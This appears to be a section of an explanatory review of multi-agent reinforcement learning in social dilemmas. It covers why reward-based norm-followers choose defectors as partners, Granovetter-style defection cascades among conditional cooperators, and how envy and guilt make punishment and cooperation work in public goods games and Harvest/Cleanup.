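| Selfish | $r_i$ | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | $r_i + r_j$ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated last time | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | $1 - \lvert r_i - r_j \rvert / (r_i + r_j)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
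| Kind | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | $-(r_i + r_j)$ | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious | 5 for defecting if the partner cooperated last time | 0 | 0 | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 |
| Inequality | $\lvert r_i - r_j \rvert / (r_i + r_j)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 5 for defecting | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

### Why the norm-follower picks defectors

The norm-followers learned to cooperate almost all the time, and faster than any other type. But they still defected by accident, because every agent in this experiment moves at random 5 per cent of the time to keep exploring. Under the paper's formula, a random move is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, so a norm-follower defects by accident in 2.5 per cent of its games.

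A norm-follower that defects by accident loses 5 if its partner cooperated last time, which averages 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game with a cooperative partner. If its partner defected last time, the norm doesn't apply and it loses nothing. The agent sees everyone's last move before it picks a partner, so it can tell which partners are safe. Its highest possible reward is zero, and only a partner that has just defected guarantees that.

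Tennant and colleagues also write that selfish agents cooperated slightly above "the 5% chance level". That figure would be right if every random move were the opposite of the agent's preferred move, but their formula implies 2.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the norm-follower would lose 0.25 per game with a cooperative partner and would still do better with defectors.

A difference of 0.125 is small for a network to detect, but the difference is much larger early in training. An agent that still defects half the time loses 2.5 per game with partners that have just cooperated. So it may learn to avoid cooperators before it has learned to cooperate, and afterwards it has no reason to go back to them.

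The size of the penalty doesn't affect this reasoning. If the penalty were 1 instead of 5, all of this agent's possible rewards would shrink by the same factor, and defectors would still come out ahead. Tennant and colleagues found that smaller penalties left their overall results unchanged.

In the population where norm-followers were the majority, they mostly picked the anti-utilitarian and the aggressive agent, which were probably the most reliable defectors. The selfish and malicious agents sometimes cooperated, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to the advantage of being picked more often.

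The norm-followers were exploited because they chose defectors as partners and then cooperated with them. As in the pair experiments, their reward gave them no reason to prefer either move against a defector. They may have kept cooperating because a neural network uses the same weights in different situations. A network that has learned to avoid defecting against cooperators is likely to give defection a slightly lower estimated value against defectors too.

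### Who gains

A norm-follower that picks a defector and cooperates gets a game reward of 0, apart from occasional accidents, while the defector gets 4. Two norm-followers playing each other would get about 3 each. So the norm-follower gives up nearly 3 points of game reward to avoid an expected penalty of 0.125. It doesn't count this as a loss because its total reward doesn't include game reward.

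Norm-followers had the lowest game reward of any type in the study, but their intrinsic reward was high in many populations, especially when they were in the majority. A designer who checked only whether these agents followed their norm would have missed their low game reward.

The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents got especially high game rewards in this population, partly because they played so many games. If all eight norm-followers split their choices evenly between these two agents, each of the two would play four extra games per episode and get 16 points from them. In a fully cooperative population, an agent that starts one game and is chosen for another gets 6 points. Partner selection brought defectors more partners here, whereas among selfish agents it can discourage defection by leaving defectors without partners.

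The anti-utilitarian agent got a high intrinsic reward in most populations but not in this one. Its reward rises as the pair's total payoff falls. That total is lowest, at 2, when both agents defect, but it is 4 when one agent exploits a norm-follower. The anti-utilitarian agent learned to avoid norm-followers and pick the aggressive agent instead, but it couldn't stop norm-followers from picking it. The aggressive and malicious agents, by contrast, got their highest intrinsic rewards in this population.

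### Cooperation under different majorities

Cooperation reached about 70 per cent when the majority was utilitarian or kind, but only about 60 per cent when it was norm-following. Each population had ten dependable cooperators among its 16 agents, eight of the majority type and one of each of the other two. The gap must therefore come from who played whom or from how the remaining six agents behaved. Tennant and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the norm-followers' choice of partners, since every game they start with a defector adds a defection to the count.

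Cooperation also changed at different times in the three populations, so a short experiment would have ranked them differently. With a majority of norm-followers, cooperation dropped within the first 1,000 episodes and then stayed at about 60 per cent. With a utilitarian majority, it stayed near 60 per cent for the first 10,000 episodes and settled at the higher level after about 13,000. With a kind majority, it rose early, dipped to about 60 per cent around episode 9,000, and then recovered. The kind agents themselves defected more during the dip because, according to Tennant and colleagues, defectors were still more likely to be picked.

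The worse-off player in each game also did best under a utilitarian or kind majority, averaging about 1.5 points. It did well under an equality majority too, because there was little exploitation. In the other populations, including the norm-following one, it got between 0.5 and 1.0 points.

An anti-utilitarian majority produced the least cooperation. Equality was still high there, because most games ended in mutual defection.

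### Selfish agents among agents that value equality

Selfish agents mostly defected. With a utilitarian majority they cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate had fallen to about 10 per cent by the second half of training. A selfish agent kept cooperating at a high rate, close to 40 per cent, only in the population with an equality majority.

This is odd, because the equality agents weren't especially cooperative. In this game, a pair's equality score is 1 if both players make the same move and 0 if they don't. If an equality agent's partner cooperates with probability $p$, the agent earns $p$ on average by cooperating and $1 - p$ by defecting, so it does best to make the move it expects from its partner. Mutual defection earns it as much as mutual cooperation, and its population reached equality through both about equally often. Even so, the average equality score stayed below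 about 0.7, so one player exploited the other in roughly 30 per cent of games or more.

Tennant and colleagues note that equality agents cooperated about 40 per cent of the time in this population, and say that this must have led the selfish agent to cooperate at a similar rate, but they don't explain how. Equality agents may tend to copy their partner's last move, as that is their only clue to its next one. Defecting earns a selfish agent 1 point more than cooperating in the current game, but if its next partner copies the defection, it earns 3 points less in that game. Cooperating would then earn it more overall if more than about a third of its next partners were copiers, and equality agents make up eight of the 15 possible partners.

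The way these agents learn makes it hard for them to discover this. The playing network observes only the partner's last move (in the pair experiments, it also observed the agent's own), and the partner chose that move without knowing what the agent was about to do. When a selfish agent defects, its next update includes the extra point but nothing about how later partners will treat it. It can learn the advantage of a good reputation only indirectly, by meeting more cooperation during periods when it happens to be cooperating itself. Cooperation learned this way would be unstable, and cooperation did fluctuate much more with an equality majority than with an inequality majority, although the average level was similar.

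The 40 per cent figure also comes from just one selfish agent in each of 20 runs. The average could mean that every selfish agent cooperated some of the time, or that eight cooperated throughout and 12 never did. The difference matters to a designer who wants to use equality agents to influence selfish ones.

### How far the findings reach

The explanation for the norm-followers' choices follows closely from their reward formula, and the malicious agents' behavior gives it some independent support. Malicious agents gain 5 for exactly the action that makes norm-followers lose 5, so they should look for cooperators. When malicious agents were the majority, the norm-following and kind agents were popular partners. But Tennant and colleagues didn't test whether the norm-followers' preference for defectors went away when the norm changed, which would be more direct evidence.

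The preference for defectors also depends on agents continuing to explore. In the pair experiments, random moves fell to zero by the end of training. If they did here, a norm-follower that always cooperated would lose nothing with a cooperative partner and would have no reason to prefer defectors, although it might keep picking them because of what it learned earlier. Whether deployed agents would develop the same preference depends partly on how often they break their own norm by mistake and whether they are still learning when they do.

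The study used a single game with two moves, and every agent could see the others' last moves. With a longer record, an agent could tell a habitual defector from a cooperator that had defected once, but this wouldn't help a norm-follower, which would only get better at finding the habitual defectors. How common each type is may matter more, but each type made up either half or one sixteenth of the population, so the results don't show how many norm-followers it takes to make exploitation worthwhile.

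In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini dropped the assumption that agents know a stranger's last move. Their agents can leave a partner for a random new one. All of them are self-interested, so the study doesn't test norms. But the same reasoning suggests that a norm-follower in this setting would leave partners that cooperate and stay with those that defect.

The original group has since used intrinsic moral rewards to fine-tune a language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*). The training could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies it learned carried over to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were so similar that it is hard to show the model had learned anything general. The model also played against one assigned opponent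 at a time, as in the 2023 experiments, so a preference for defectors could not have appeared.

### Which changes to the norm should help

Several small changes to the reward should remove the preference for defectors, the exploitation, or both. The table compares these changes for an agent that looks one game ahead, defects or cooperates by accident in 2.5 per cent of games, and has a partner that repeats its last move.

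| Reward | Expected reward with a cooperator | Expected reward with a defector | Preferred partner | Best move against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original norm | −0.125 | 0 | Defector | Either |
| 5 for cooperating with a partner that cooperated last time | 4.875 | 0 | Cooperator | Either |
| 5 for cooperating with anyone (the kind agent) | 4.875 | 4.875 | Either | Cooperate |
| Original norm, and −5 for picking a partner that defected last time | −0.125 | −5 | Cooperator | Either |
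| Original norm, and −5 for cooperating with a partner that defected last time | −0.125 | −0.125 | Either | Defect |
| Original norm plus the agent's own game reward | 2.90 | 0.98 | Cooperator | Defect |

Replacing the penalty with a bonus changes which partners an agent prefers, but not its incentive to cooperate with an assigned one. Whenever the partner cooperated last time, the bonus version gives 5 more reward than the penalty version for either move, so an agent with an assigned partner still gains exactly 5 by cooperating instead of defecting. When the agent can choose its partner, it can earn the bonus only with a cooperator, so its preference between partners reverses. A designer who tested both versions only with assigned partners would probably see no difference.

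Tennant and colleagues trained agents with only two of these rewards, the original norm and the kind agent's. Both types end up cooperating nearly all the time, but only the norm-follower has a reason to prefer defectors. The 10-point difference in cooperation between their populations is therefore a rough estimate of how much that preference reduces cooperation, though the two types also learned at different speeds. Kind agents can still be exploited, because they get the same reward for cooperating with a defector as with anyone else.

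A penalty for picking defectors extends the norm to the choice of partner, which it previously didn't cover. The penalty would keep norm-followers from seeking out exploiters, but exploiters could still pick norm-followers, who would still have no reason to defect in response.

To make exploitation unprofitable, the agent has to defect against defectors, which leaves an exploiter with 1 point per game instead of 4. A penalty for cooperating with defectors would make the agent do this. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues mentioned a norm of punishing defectors as something still to be tested. Adding the agent's own game reward to what it learns from would also make it defect against defectors, and would make cooperators the better partners. The agent would then weigh game reward against the penalty for exploiting a cooperator. That penalty has to be above 1 to outweigh the gain from exploiting,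 and below about 80 so that the risk of incurring it by accident doesn't drive the agent back to choosing defectors as partners.

Both of these changes make the norm-follower retaliate. Every agent in these populations defects by accident at least once in 40 games on average. After each accident, it looks like a defector to its next partner, which then defects against it.

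## How can a few defectors bring down cooperation in a whole group?

A norm-follower that retaliates against defectors is a conditional cooperator. One defector can be enough to make a whole group of conditional cooperators stop cooperating, depending on how many others each agent needs to see cooperating to keep doing so itself. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the logic in the 1970s, using riots as his example.

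### Two crowds that differ in one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. He imagines 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. He remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

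The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. If $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r(t)$ is the share rioting at time $t$, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter applied this to 100 people with normally distributed thresholds and an average of 25. As he widened the spread around that average, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold had not moved. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a group to its distribution.

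### Ten agents and one defector

Suppose ten agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and each cooperates as long as at least that many of the others do. When all ten cooperate, each sees nine others cooperating, so every threshold is met. If a defector replaces the agent with threshold 0, which cooperates unconditionally, the other nine each see only eight others cooperating, so the agent with threshold 9 stops. The remaining cooperators then each see seven others, so the agent with threshold 8 stops. This continues until only the agent with threshold 1 is cooperating, and then it stops too. In a defection cascade like this one, each defection leads the next conditional cooperator to defect.

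If the most demanding agent's threshold had been 8 instead of 9, eight other cooperators would have been enough for each of the nine, and all of them would have kept cooperating. The average threshold is 5.5 in the group that collapses and 5.4 in the group that doesn't, counting the defector's as 10 because even nine cooperators can't satisfy it.

| Group | Average threshold | Agents still cooperating |
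|---|---|---|
| Original ten agents | 4.5 | 10 |
| Defector replaces the agent with threshold 9 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Defector replaces the agent with threshold 6 | 4.9 | 6 |
| Defector replaces the agent with threshold 3 | 5.2 | 3 |
| Defector replaces the agent with threshold 0, and threshold 9 becomes 8 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Defector replaces the agent with threshold 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

The cascade stops at the threshold of the agent that the defector replaced. If that agent had threshold 6, the agents with thresholds 9, 8 and 7 stop cooperating. The remaining six keep cooperating because each sees five other cooperators and none needs more than five.

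Chance therefore matters a great deal when designers don't control the exact mix of thresholds. If we draw nine agents' thresholds at random from 1 to 9 and add one defector, all nine stop cooperating in about 26 per cent of groups ($10^8/9^9$). In about 35 per cent ($(8/9)^9$), nobody follows the defector because nobody has a threshold of 9.

Thresholds like these can come from the values described earlier. Suppose each of $N$ agents can keep a token or contribute it, and every agent receives $a$ for each token contributed. Contributing costs an agent $1-a$ and leaves it one token behind everyone who kept theirs. Keeping the token leaves it one ahead of everyone who contributed. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, with envy $\alpha$ and guilt $\beta$, the agent contributes if the number of other contributors, $m$, satisfies

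$$\frac{m}{N-1} \;\ge\; \frac{1-a+\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With ten agents, $a = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.9$, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ needs eight other contributors and an agent with $\alpha = 2$ needs nine. In the example above, this difference determines whether nine agents cooperate or none do.

Cooperation among the nine agents that survive the defector can still collapse, because learning agents sometimes move at random. Suppose every agent responds to the previous round, and the agent with threshold 3 defects once by accident. The others see seven cooperators, so both agents with threshold 8 stop. The agent with threshold 3 cooperates again in the next round, but those two have already stopped, and the cascade runs to the end. If each agent defects by accident in 2.5 per cent of rounds, the rate in Tennant and colleagues' populations, an accident that sets off the collapse happens in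 about 16 per cent of rounds. The original ten agents, by contrast, recover from any accident. Even if all of them defected at once, the unconditional cooperator would start again, the agent with threshold 1 would join it, and the others would follow in order.

### How people's contributions decay

Cooperation among people also unravels, though less abruptly. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) investigated why people contribute less to a common project the longer they play. They put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, a student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing one cost the student 0.6 and gave the whole group 1.6.

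In one part of the experiment, students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, with real money at stake. In the other part, they played ten rounds in groups that the researchers reshuffled each round, and guessed each time what the others would give. Reversing the order of the parts in half the sessions made no detectable difference to the tables.

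According to the tables, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more, and 23 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing no matter what the others did. Another 12 per cent behaved like conditional cooperators up to a point, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining 10 per cent fitted no pattern. Contributions declined in all six sessions. On average, they started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round.

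Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline mainly to conditional cooperators who only partly match what others give. On average, players' contribution tables were close to a rule of giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average. If a group starts at 8 tokens and everyone applies this rule to the previous round's average, contributions fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle near 1.7. In a simulation where everyone fully matched the others, contributions stayed at about 8. When every simulated player used the average table, contributions fell in almost the same way as with the real mix of types, except in the last rounds. They conclude that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway.

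That simulation doesn't fully remove the free riders, because the table of average contributions it uses seems to include their zeros. Without the 23 per cent of students who always give nothing, the rest would each give about 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 times the others' average, and contributions would settle near 2.8 tokens. So the conclusion holds, but contributions would stop falling at a higher level than in the simulation.

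Many later experiments have also found conditional cooperators. The table method comes from Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's *Are people conditionally cooperative* (2001). Herrmann and Thöni repeated that study in Russia in 2009 and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types. In *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2025) accept that many studies have replicated the finding but question how well the tables measure conditional cooperation. When people play against computers, so that nobody else gains from their contributions, about half still fill in the table like conditional cooperators, and some of them may have misunderstood the game.

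Confused players could also cause a decline by contributing less as they learn that contributing costs them money, but learning can't be the whole explanation. Fischbacher and Gächter point to an experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after the game was restarted, although the players had already had time to learn.

### Telling a cascade from dilution

A group's total contributions can fall even if defection hasn't spread. If one of ten equal contributors becomes a defector and the other nine carry on as before, the group loses a tenth of its contributions through dilution. In a cascade, the other nine also contribute less. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding the defector while the other agents' policies are frozen, then repeating the experiment while those agents keep learning. Any additional loss in the second experiment comes from the other agents' response.

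A sudden collapse isn't proof of a cascade either. If a defector replaces one cleaner in Cleanup and the others clean as much as before, the waste may still reach the level at which no apples grow. The students, on the other hand, were responding to each other, yet their contributions fell gradually.

*D3C* (2020) analyses a case of pure dilution, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player who always defects adds 1 to every cooperator's loss and leaves the remaining players in a smaller version of the same dilemma. The paper's formula gives a cooperator in a group of ten a loss of 8.1 with no defectors, 8.2 with five and 8.5 with eight, compared with 9 if everyone defects. Cooperating with the remaining cooperators is still worthwhile, so one player's defection gives the others no reason to defect too.

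Dilution can still leave the cooperators with nothing. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained six agents to share a resource. At each step one unit became available, and each agent either claimed it or yielded. A lone claimer got the whole unit, several claimers wasted part of it and split the rest, and if nobody claimed it, it went to the agent that had least. Agents trained to maximise a welfare measure that favours the worst-off learned to yield. Savcı then froze their policy and trained a selfish agent against them, and it took everything. The collective return didn't fall, and no other agent became a defector.

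### Do learning agents show cascades?

A game's payoffs give a first indication of whether to expect a cascade. In games with *fear*, defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, so each defection gives the remaining cooperators another reason to defect. In games with only *greed*, defecting earns more while most others cooperate, but this advantage disappears as more agents defect, so some self-interested agents should keep cooperating.

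Guo and colleagues found greed in Cleanup. The results of Willis and colleagues fit this reasoning, since adding selfish learners to Cleanup didn't cause a collapse like the one in Harvest, although the larger groups may have cleaned less than would have been best. This evidence is only indirect, because Willis and colleagues changed the size of the group and not the share of defectors.

Hughes and colleagues varied the share of defectors in Cleanup, but their method couldn't produce a cascade. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), they created defectors by preventing some agents from cleaning during training. The others received a small reward for the group's success, which gave them a reason to keep cleaning. The resulting Schelling diagram therefore doesn't show whether a cooperator would defect if it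 could.

Some learning agents match each other's level of cooperation, as a cascade requires. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) trained agents in Cleanup to match how much another agent cleaned. The other agent, a selfish learner, began to clean as well. If it had been unable to clean, the matching agents would presumably have cleaned less.

The closest test of a cascade is in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), which disturbed the strategies of random fractions of a cooperating population and let all the agents continue learning. Cooperation didn't fully recover in any of 500 simulations when every agent learned at the same rate, but it always did when learning rates varied. This shows that disturbing part of a population can do lasting damage to cooperation, although the disturbance was temporary and its direction was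 random, so it wasn't the same as adding a permanent defector.

Experiments that varied other conditions found both gradual and abrupt declines. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cooperation fell steadily as agents made more random moves, on grids from 30 × 30 to 50 × 50. All the agents shared one policy, so none could stop cooperating independently, which may have made the decline more gradual. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) instead raised the temptation to defect and found a sudden loss of cooperation among agents that took reputation into account.

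Averages can hide such a jump. In the same study, there was a range of temptations at which the population could end up with either high or low cooperation. As temptation rose, the low outcome became more likely, so average cooperation fell gradually. An experimenter who plotted only the average over many runs could mistake a series of sudden collapses for a smooth decline. (Groups of language-model agents also do worse as the share with cooperative strategies falls, according to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026).)

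Groups of learners can sometimes recover after nearly everyone has defected, even if none of them is an unconditional cooperator. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cooperation fell rapidly over the first 3,000 training steps and then rose again, unless defectors had taken over completely. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) started with only defectors in a public goods game and gave agents an extra reward for local cooperation. When the game multiplied contributions by 4.7, a few random acts of cooperation were enough to get the whole population cooperating within 90 steps, but at 4.1 cooperation never appeared.

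### What can stop a cascade

Unconditional cooperators can help, but it matters which agents they replace. In the example of ten agents with thresholds from 0 to 9, suppose a designer makes the agent with threshold 1 unconditional. If a defector then replaces one of the two unconditional cooperators, only the other one keeps cooperating. If the designer instead makes the agent with threshold 9 unconditional, the same replacement causes no other agent to defect, because no agent with threshold 9 remains to defect first.

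The outcome also depends on the game. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) added agents that always cooperate to populations whose other members changed strategy by an evolutionary process, not by reinforcement learning. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator, cooperation among the other agents jumped from almost none to complete when these committed cooperators reached about 15 per cent of the population. There was no such jump in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Hawk–Dove game, where exploiting a cooperator gives the best result and mutual defection the worst, adding committed cooperators made the others cooperate less.

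In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), a selfish learner exploited a partner that always cooperated but learned to cooperate with one that reciprocated. An unconditional cooperator can hold a group of conditional cooperators together, but it also gives a selfish agent another target. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) placed one cooperative learner among agents programmed to defect against anyone whose reputation was below 0.5. When the learner was at the hub of a network, connected to many others, its good reputation set off a cascade of cooperation. Because the threshold was programmed, the experiment doesn't show that agents would learn one themselves.

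Small neighbourhoods can limit how far defection spreads. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 self-interested agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma only with their neighbours in a network. In networks with randomly placed links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when agents averaged more than about six neighbours. But defection could still spread when agents had few neighbours. In another type of network, agents started with four neighbours each, and mutual defection increased when the researchers redirected some links to random agents, which shortened the routes between agents without adding links.

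In that second type of network, mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent of games when the average route was longer than 3.5 links, and exceeded 90 per cent when the average was below 3. Long routes therefore protected only some cooperation. Son and colleagues didn't add defectors to a group that was already cooperating, so their results are better evidence of where cooperation can develop than of how it breaks down.

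Granovetter gives a different reason to expect networks to stop cascades, which is that a cascade is easy to interrupt if it needs every agent to respond in exactly the right order. The defection cascade among ten agents works like a smaller version of his riot. The defector is the instigator, the agent with threshold 9 follows after one defection, the agent with threshold 8 after two, and so on. When he simulated crowds in which people gave extra weight to their friends' behaviour, the crowd of 100 with evenly spaced thresholds most often ended with a single rioter. The crowd with the gap in its thresholds rarely ended with more than five to ten.

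If agents update slowly, by responding to an average over many rounds, one accidental defection may not take any of them below their threshold for cooperating, but a permanent defector eventually will. The Zurich students updated slowly. When guessing what others would contribute, they gave their own previous guess a weight of about 0.57 and the others' latest contributions a weight of about 0.42. Their contributions still fell, though much more slowly than those of simulated players who expected each round to repeat the last.

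A mixture of slow and fast learners may work better than making everyone slow. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* also compared populations whose learning rates averaged 0.2 but varied by different amounts. Populations with more varied rates could sustain cooperation when cooperating brought a smaller benefit relative to its cost, possibly because slow learners keep reciprocating while fast learners defect, so the fast learners still have cooperators to return to.

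Agents can also respond in proportion to the number of defectors instead of giving up cooperation. Savcı trained a team to estimate from other agents' behaviour how many were taking more than their share, and to contest only as many claims as necessary. A selfish agent trained against this team got 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, compared with six times against a team that always yielded. It hardly claimed anything for the first three quarters of an episode, then claimed about 65 per cent of the time in the last quarter, when the team had little time to respond. Against an agent programmed to claim at every step, the defence weakened as contested claims wasted more of the resource.

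## When do selfish or envious agents produce cooperation?

The team in Savcı's study limited a selfish agent by contesting its claims, which also wasted part of the resource. A punisher usually has to give something up, often for no immediate benefit. Whether a threat to punish is credible therefore depends on what the punisher values, and envy can make it credible.

### A threat worth carrying out

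Two players hold 5 points each. One takes 2 from the other, which leaves the victim with 3 and the taker with 7. The victim can now give up 1 point to remove 3 from the taker, which leaves the victim with 2 and the taker with 4.

| Victim | Value of doing nothing | Value of punishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 2 | Do nothing |
| Altruistic (counts only the taker's payoff) | 7 | 4 | Do nothing |
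| Envious, α = 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | Do nothing |
| Envious, α = 1 | −1 | 0 | Punish |

Under the inequity-aversion formula, the envious victim loses α in utility for every point by which the taker is ahead. Punishing takes 1 point from the victim but narrows the gap from 4 to 2, which is worth 2α, so the victim gains overall if α is above 1/2. Under Fehr and Schmidt's general rule for two players, someone who is behind will give up 1 point if the other player then loses more than (1 + α)/α points. At α = 4, the other player must lose more than 1.25 points.

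A taker that expects punishment expects to end with 4 instead of 5, so it leaves the victim alone and neither agent loses anything. A selfish victim could make the same threat but would have no reason to carry it out.

A taker that learns by trial and error has to experience punishment before it can be deterred. If the victim punishes with probability $p$, taking earns $7 - 3p$ on average, which is more than 5 as long as $p$ is below 2/3. A victim that is still learning and punishes only half the time therefore doesn't deter the taker. Each punishment also cuts the pair's total from 10 to 6, while taking only moves points from one player to the other.

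Envious agents also react to any gap, whatever caused it. If the players had simply started with 3 and 7, the poorer one would have had the same reason to accept a loss to narrow the gap. Hughes and colleagues found this behaviour in a small test game where two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples and the neighbour had done nothing to them.

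### How few players it takes

Fehr and Schmidt worked out how inequity aversion affects behavior in a public goods game with $n$ players. The payoffs are those of the token game described earlier, where each point contributed returns $a$ to every player, with $a$ between $1/n$ and 1.

Without punishment, a player with $a + \beta < 1$ never contributes, because it gets back only $a$ in money and at most $\beta$ in relief from guilt. Let $k$ be the number of such players. If

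$$\frac{k}{n-1} > \frac{a}{2},$$

the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. Equilibria with contributions also exist if every other player $j$ has $a + \beta_j > 1$ and satisfies

$$\frac{k}{n-1} < \frac{a+\beta_j-1}{\alpha_j+\beta_j}.$$

This is nearly the same condition as the threshold in the ten-agent cascade, counted in free riders instead of contributors.

One selfish player can be enough to end all contributions. With $a = 0.4$ and four players, a single free rider makes the left side 1/3, which is above 0.2, so nobody contributes however much guilt the other three have. The same holds for any group of up to five. From bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt estimated that about 40 per cent of people have a $\beta$ of 0.6, just enough to make them willing to contribute at this value of $a$, and that the rest have less. Only about 2.6 per cent of randomly drawn groups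 of four would then contain no free rider. Laboratory results fit this prediction fairly well. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

In the second version of the game, players see what everyone contributed and can then pay $c$ for each point they remove from somebody else. Purely selfish players still contribute nothing, since none of them would pay to punish. But suppose $n'$ players are what Fehr and Schmidt call "conditionally cooperative enforcers", with $a + \beta \ge 1$ and

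$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha) - (n'-1)(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Everyone contributing everything is then an equilibrium, even if all players except the enforcers are completely selfish. If a selfish player gives less, the enforcers reduce its payoff to the level of their own, so it gains nothing.

The table shows what this condition requires in a group of four when the enforcers have $\beta = 0.6$.

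| Enforcers | Each point spent must remove more than (α = 1) | Each point spent must remove more than (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A lone enforcer needs a powerful punishment because spending points on it puts the enforcer behind every player it isn't punishing. However envious the enforcer is, each point it spends must remove more than $n - 1$ points, which means more than 9 in a group of ten. With two players, the condition reduces to $c < \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. When 1 point removes 3, $\alpha$ must exceed 1/2, the threshold in the opening example.

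Envy therefore has opposite effects in the two games. Without punishment, a more envious player stops contributing sooner because it minds the free riders more, but with punishment it is a better enforcer. In the experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that the paper uses for comparison, the same people played both versions in groups of four with $a = 0.4$. In the last round, most of them gave little or nothing without punishment, while about 80 per cent gave everything they had with punishment.

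These results don't show which equilibrium a group will reach. Even when punishment is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on full contribution because it is equal and gives the group the most. Agents that start with random moves and adjust by trial and error won't reliably reach full contribution just because it has those advantages.

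### Envy in Harvest, guilt in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues tested whether learning agents would find such outcomes. They trained groups of five agents in the games Harvest and Cleanup, giving some or all of the agents either envy or guilt. They compared these groups with selfish groups, which did badly in both games.

| Value | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | One envious agent in five is enough to keep the apples growing | No improvement |
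| Guilt | A small improvement when all five have it | High collective return when all five have it, with two agents doing much of the cleaning |

This pattern arises because avoiding the penalty has different effects in the two games. An envious agent uses its beam to fine agents that get ahead. In Harvest, an agent can escape the fines by picking fewer apples, which is the restraint the group needs. In Cleanup, picking fewer apples doesn't clean the river. An agent could avoid fines by standing in a corner while the waste built up.

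Guilt works in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which helps apples grow for the other agents. In Harvest, the effect of leaving an apple depends on how many other apples are nearby and which agent gets to them first. These conditions change constantly, so guilt gives the agent a noisy signal to learn from.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion acts as an early warning. An agent that overharvests gets a penalty within a few steps, whereas the damage to the apples may not show up for hundreds of steps.

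Hughes and colleagues are less clear about how many guilty agents Cleanup needs. They write in one place that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that the whole group must have guilt. They also describe guilty agents as quite exploitable. This may be because guilt, in their formula, penalises an agent only when it is ahead. A guilty agent that cleans while a selfish one eats soon falls behind and loses part of its reason to clean.

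A single envious agent succeeds in Harvest in large part because the beam is so strong. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game, a lone enforcer with that much envy in a group of five would need each point it spends to remove more than 4.8 points, and the beam removes 50. One envious agent might not be enough with a weaker beam, which matters to anyone who wants to use the result.

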